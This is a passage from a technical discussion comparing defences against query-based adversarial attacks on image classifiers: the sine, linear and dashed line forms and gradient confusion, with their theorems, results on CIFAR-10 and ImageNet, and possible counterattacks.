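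The Pendulum attack by Dashtbani and colleagues needs very little such knowledge. The attacker tries to lower the returned margin as usual until $k$ attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it until another $k$ fail, and keeps alternating. Against the sine form on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, ordinary Square succeeded on 45.80% of images. Pendulum succeeded on 74.88% with $k = 5$ and 81.42% with $k = 10$. The successful attacks with $k = 10$ took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for ordinary Square. At the price quoted earlier, 2,946 queries cost about seven dollars per image.

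The query count may be high partly because the attacker can leave a false minimum in the wrong direction. The returned margin rises on both sides of $L = 4.28$, so an attacker who tries to raise it may move back towards a true margin of 6 and have to start again.

Fu and colleagues tried a similar attack on ImageNet, switching direction after 23 failed attempts, with a budget of 2,500 queries. On the network RegNet-Y with the sine form, accuracy was 61.7% under ordinary Square and 41.5% under the switching attack. With the linear form, it was 79.9% and 17.5%. Because the linear form reverses every small comparison within an interval, it does better than the sine form against an ordinary attacker but worse against one who switches direction.

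### Dashed line defence

To make both directions unreliable, Fu and colleagues use two branches in every interval. If $x$ is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the defence returns the bottom of the interval plus one of

$$\text{upper: } h\tau + (1-h)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{lower: } h\tau - h\,x$$

with $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$. On the upper branch the returned margin rises with the true one, and on the lower branch it falls. The interval is cut into narrow stripes, each 0.12 logits wide in the main experiments, which alternate between the branches:

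| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | upper | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | upper | 4.39 |

An attacker who is trying to lower the returned margin accepts a move from 4.1 to 4.0. From there, every smaller true margin in the interval produces a higher returned margin, so the search stalls. If the attacker tries to raise the returned margin instead, the search soon reaches the upper branch, where higher returned margins mean larger true margins.

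The guarantee is for a version that picks the branch at random for every query, choosing the upper one with probability $q$. Suppose the true margin starts at $\tau$ or more and no single step changes it by as much as $c$. An ordinary search then has to land on the upper branch many times in a row, and even with unlimited queries it succeeds with probability at most

$$q^{\lfloor \tau/c \rfloor - 1}$$

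With $q = 0.5$ and $\tau = 6$, the limit is 0.05% for $c = 0.5$, 3% for $c = 1$ and 50% for $c = 3$. It is therefore strong against small steps, but the early steps of the Square attack change large parts of the image.

By a second theorem, an attacker who switches direction must do so at least $2(\lfloor \tau/c \rfloor - 2)\,q(1-q)$ times on average, which is five times for $c = 0.5$. At 23 failed attempts per switch, the guaranteed minimum is only about 115 queries.

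An attacker can also easily defeat the random version by repeating a query until two different answers appear and keeping the larger one, which comes from the upper branch. This takes three queries on average when $q = 0.5$ (the paper gives five). Fu and colleagues therefore recommend fixed stripes. The two versions performed almost identically in their tests, but the theorems don't strictly cover the fixed one because its branches aren't independent from one step to the next.

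They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly, using Square with a limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. These are the percentages that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

| Version of Square | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | Sine form | Linear form | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Accepts half of the worse candidates | 36.4 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
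| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Switches direction | 5.9 | 55.7 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |

Simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates often at first and more rarely later, was the most successful attack on the dashed line defence. It left 60.9% accuracy, while the most successful attack on input noise left 53.1%. On the other two networks, the lowest accuracies for the two defences differed by 8 and 12.5 points. Input noise also made the WideResNet lose 4.2% of its correct answers before any attack, which accounts for part of the gap on that network.

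The figure of 60.9% is not a good measure of the defence's worst case, because the annealing attack is weak even against the undefended network. It left 58.1% accuracy there, where ordinary Square left 1.6%. The attack is weak because its settings make it initially accept 96% of candidates whose returned margin is one logit worse.

A better attack might invert the rule. Lower-branch answers between 0 and 1.8 never overlap with upper-branch answers between 1.8 and 6, so an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can compute the true margin from a single query. The protection therefore depends on keeping both values secret. For example, an answer of 0.60 means the true margin is $(1.8 - 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0$.

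Even without them, the attacker can compare two nearly identical images on different branches. Subtracting the lower formula from the upper one leaves exactly $x$. In the table above, the answers for true margins of 3.9 and 4.0 differ by 3.93, so the attacker can estimate from the difference how far these margins are from the bottom of the interval. None of the four attacks in the paper uses this comparison.

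### Gradient confusion

The previous rules change the margin without using information about how it depends on the input. Javeri and colleagues use the classifier's gradients to choose the returned probabilities, so that the gradient the attacker estimates points as far as possible from the true one.

The calculation uses the Jacobian $J$, a table with one row per class that contains the slopes of that class's logit with respect to every input component. Let $g$ be the slopes of the true margin with respect to the logits, and $\tilde g$ those of the altered margin. If the altered logits respond to the input as the true ones do, the two input gradients are $J^\top g$ and $J^\top \tilde g$, and their inner product is

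$$g^\top J J^\top \tilde g$$

For a given length of $\tilde g$, this is most negative when $\tilde g$ points along $-JJ^\top g$. The classifier computes that target and searches for probabilities $\tilde p$ whose slopes come as close to it as possible, while the total change $\sum_k |\tilde p_k - p_k|$ stays within 0.5. It then rescales them to add up to 1 and, if necessary, restores the original top class. These steps lengthen each query by about 15%.

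If a classifier assigns three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, returning 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 changes the probabilities by 0.4 in total and leads the attacker to target the third class instead of the second. If the three logits have input gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, the measured direction is 53° away from the true one. The budget allows this change, though the optimiser may choose a different one.

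The distortion can't easily reverse the gradient's direction completely. Raising the top class's logit always raises a softmax margin, and raising any other logit lowers it, so $g$ and $\tilde g$ have the same signs. In the right-angle case, this keeps the angle between the true and distorted gradients below 90°. Measured average angles for ten ImageNet images ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°.

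Theorem 4.4 turns the angle into a flip probability. It assumes a random switch that answers each query from the true function with probability $p$ and from the altered one otherwise, so the two queries of a pair may get answers from different functions. For a Gaussian direction and probe size $\mu$,

$$P_{\text{flip}} \ge (1-p)^2\left[\frac{\theta}{\pi} - \frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{B}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert} + \frac{\tilde B}{\lVert\nabla \tilde L\rVert}\right)\right]$$

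Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the true margin $L$ and the altered margin $\tilde L$, and $B$ and $\tilde B$ bound how fast those gradients change. The factor $(1-p)^2$ is the probability that both answers come from the altered function. The angle rule from the section on wrong signs then gives $\theta/\pi$, and the last term accounts for curvature.

The proof ignores mixed pairs, which also cause errors. In a mixed pair with a tiny probe, the gap between the two functions is much larger than the change the attacker wants to measure, so the comparison is wrong half the time. This adds about $p(1-p)$ to the flip probability. At an angle of 50°, always using the altered function gives 28% wrong signs, while a switch with $p = 0.3$ gives 35%. Javeri and colleagues argue for $p = 0$, and their defence has no switch. That choice produces fewer wrong signs, but it also leaves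 no randomness for the attacker to average away.

For a CIFAR-10 image at 50°, if $B$ and $\tilde B$ are as large as the lengths of their gradients, the curvature term reduces the bound to zero at $\mu \approx 0.0001$. Theorem 4.3, the companion result for gradient estimators, and Qin and colleagues' theorem both give only upper bounds.

The experiments are more persuasive. These are success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries:

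| Defence | Square | SignHunter | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 98.97% | 98.03% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 80.52% | 66.49% | 41.47% |
| Logit noise | 64.09% | 38.83% | 47.70% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47.31% | 21.06% | 25.11% |
| Sine form | 43.41% | 32.09% | 38.08% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.71% | 14.53% | 28.12% |

On the ImageNet vision transformer ViT-B/16, Square did better against gradient confusion (33.83%) than against the sine form (26.74%).

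The angle alone probably doesn't explain these results. It averaged only 25° to 28° during Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, and a small step against a gradient that is 27° off still lowers the true margin 89% as fast as a step against the true gradient. Yet Square failed on more than two-thirds of images, and its successes took only 11 queries on average, a tenth of the number without a defence. Square seems to either succeed almost at once or get stuck, which suggests that the altered scores create false minima at the distances it moves.

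Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers per query succeeded on 24.04% of images and Pendulum on 30.12%, both below ordinary Square's 33.83%. Averaging predictably did worse, because repeating a query to a deterministic classifier only uses up the budget. Pendulum is designed for slopes that reverse, which most of the slopes here don't do, so neither attack is a strong test of gradient confusion. Against the sine form, Pendulum succeeded on 40.53% of images, even with only 1,000 queries, far fewer than it usually needs.

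### Fixed rules and noise compared

Averaging over slightly different images can reduce the distortion from a fixed rule that changes rapidly, even though repeating one query can't. Over many stripes, the dashed line defence's average answer rises with the true margin at a rate of $q - h$, or 0.2 with the usual settings. An attacker could still find the correct direction from this average, but would need many queries because the jumps between the branches act like noise with a standard deviation of up to 3 logits. Gradient confusion may not have this weakness if its error stays similar across neighbouring images.

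Changing direction helps against the linear and sine rules but not against independent noise. Larger steps help against noise and the interval rules. The linear, sine and dashed line rules keep images from different intervals in the correct order, so a change that lowers the true margin by more than $\tau$ always looks like an improvement to the attacker.

Honest users get some wrong labels from input noise and less trustworthy scores from fixed rules. Javeri and colleagues measured the total change in the probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 0.11 for input noise, 0.28 for the sine form and 0.58 for gradient confusion, so gradient confusion moved an average of 29% of the probability to the wrong classes. The 0.58 average exceeds the budget of 0.5, probably because the rescaling comes after the optimiser applies the limit. Gradient confusion also changed the probabilities by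 a total of at least 0.07 on every image, even when the classifier was confident.

The dashed line defence can distort an individual answer even more. It can reduce a two-class margin of 5.9 logits, or 99.7% confidence, to 0.03 logits, or 51%. By contrast, Dashtbani and colleagues found that the sine form reduced their ResNet-18's calibration error from 0.0268 to 0.0220, whereas input noise of 0.01 raised it to 0.0302. An operator whose users rely on the probabilities would therefore have reason to prefer the sine form, although it is also the rule with the best-documented attack.

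That attack exists partly because Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. were proposing replacements for the older defence and had a reason to look for its weaknesses. Each paper tests its own defence only with attacks that its authors chose. The published results include no attempt by a rival to break the dashed line defence or gradient confusion.
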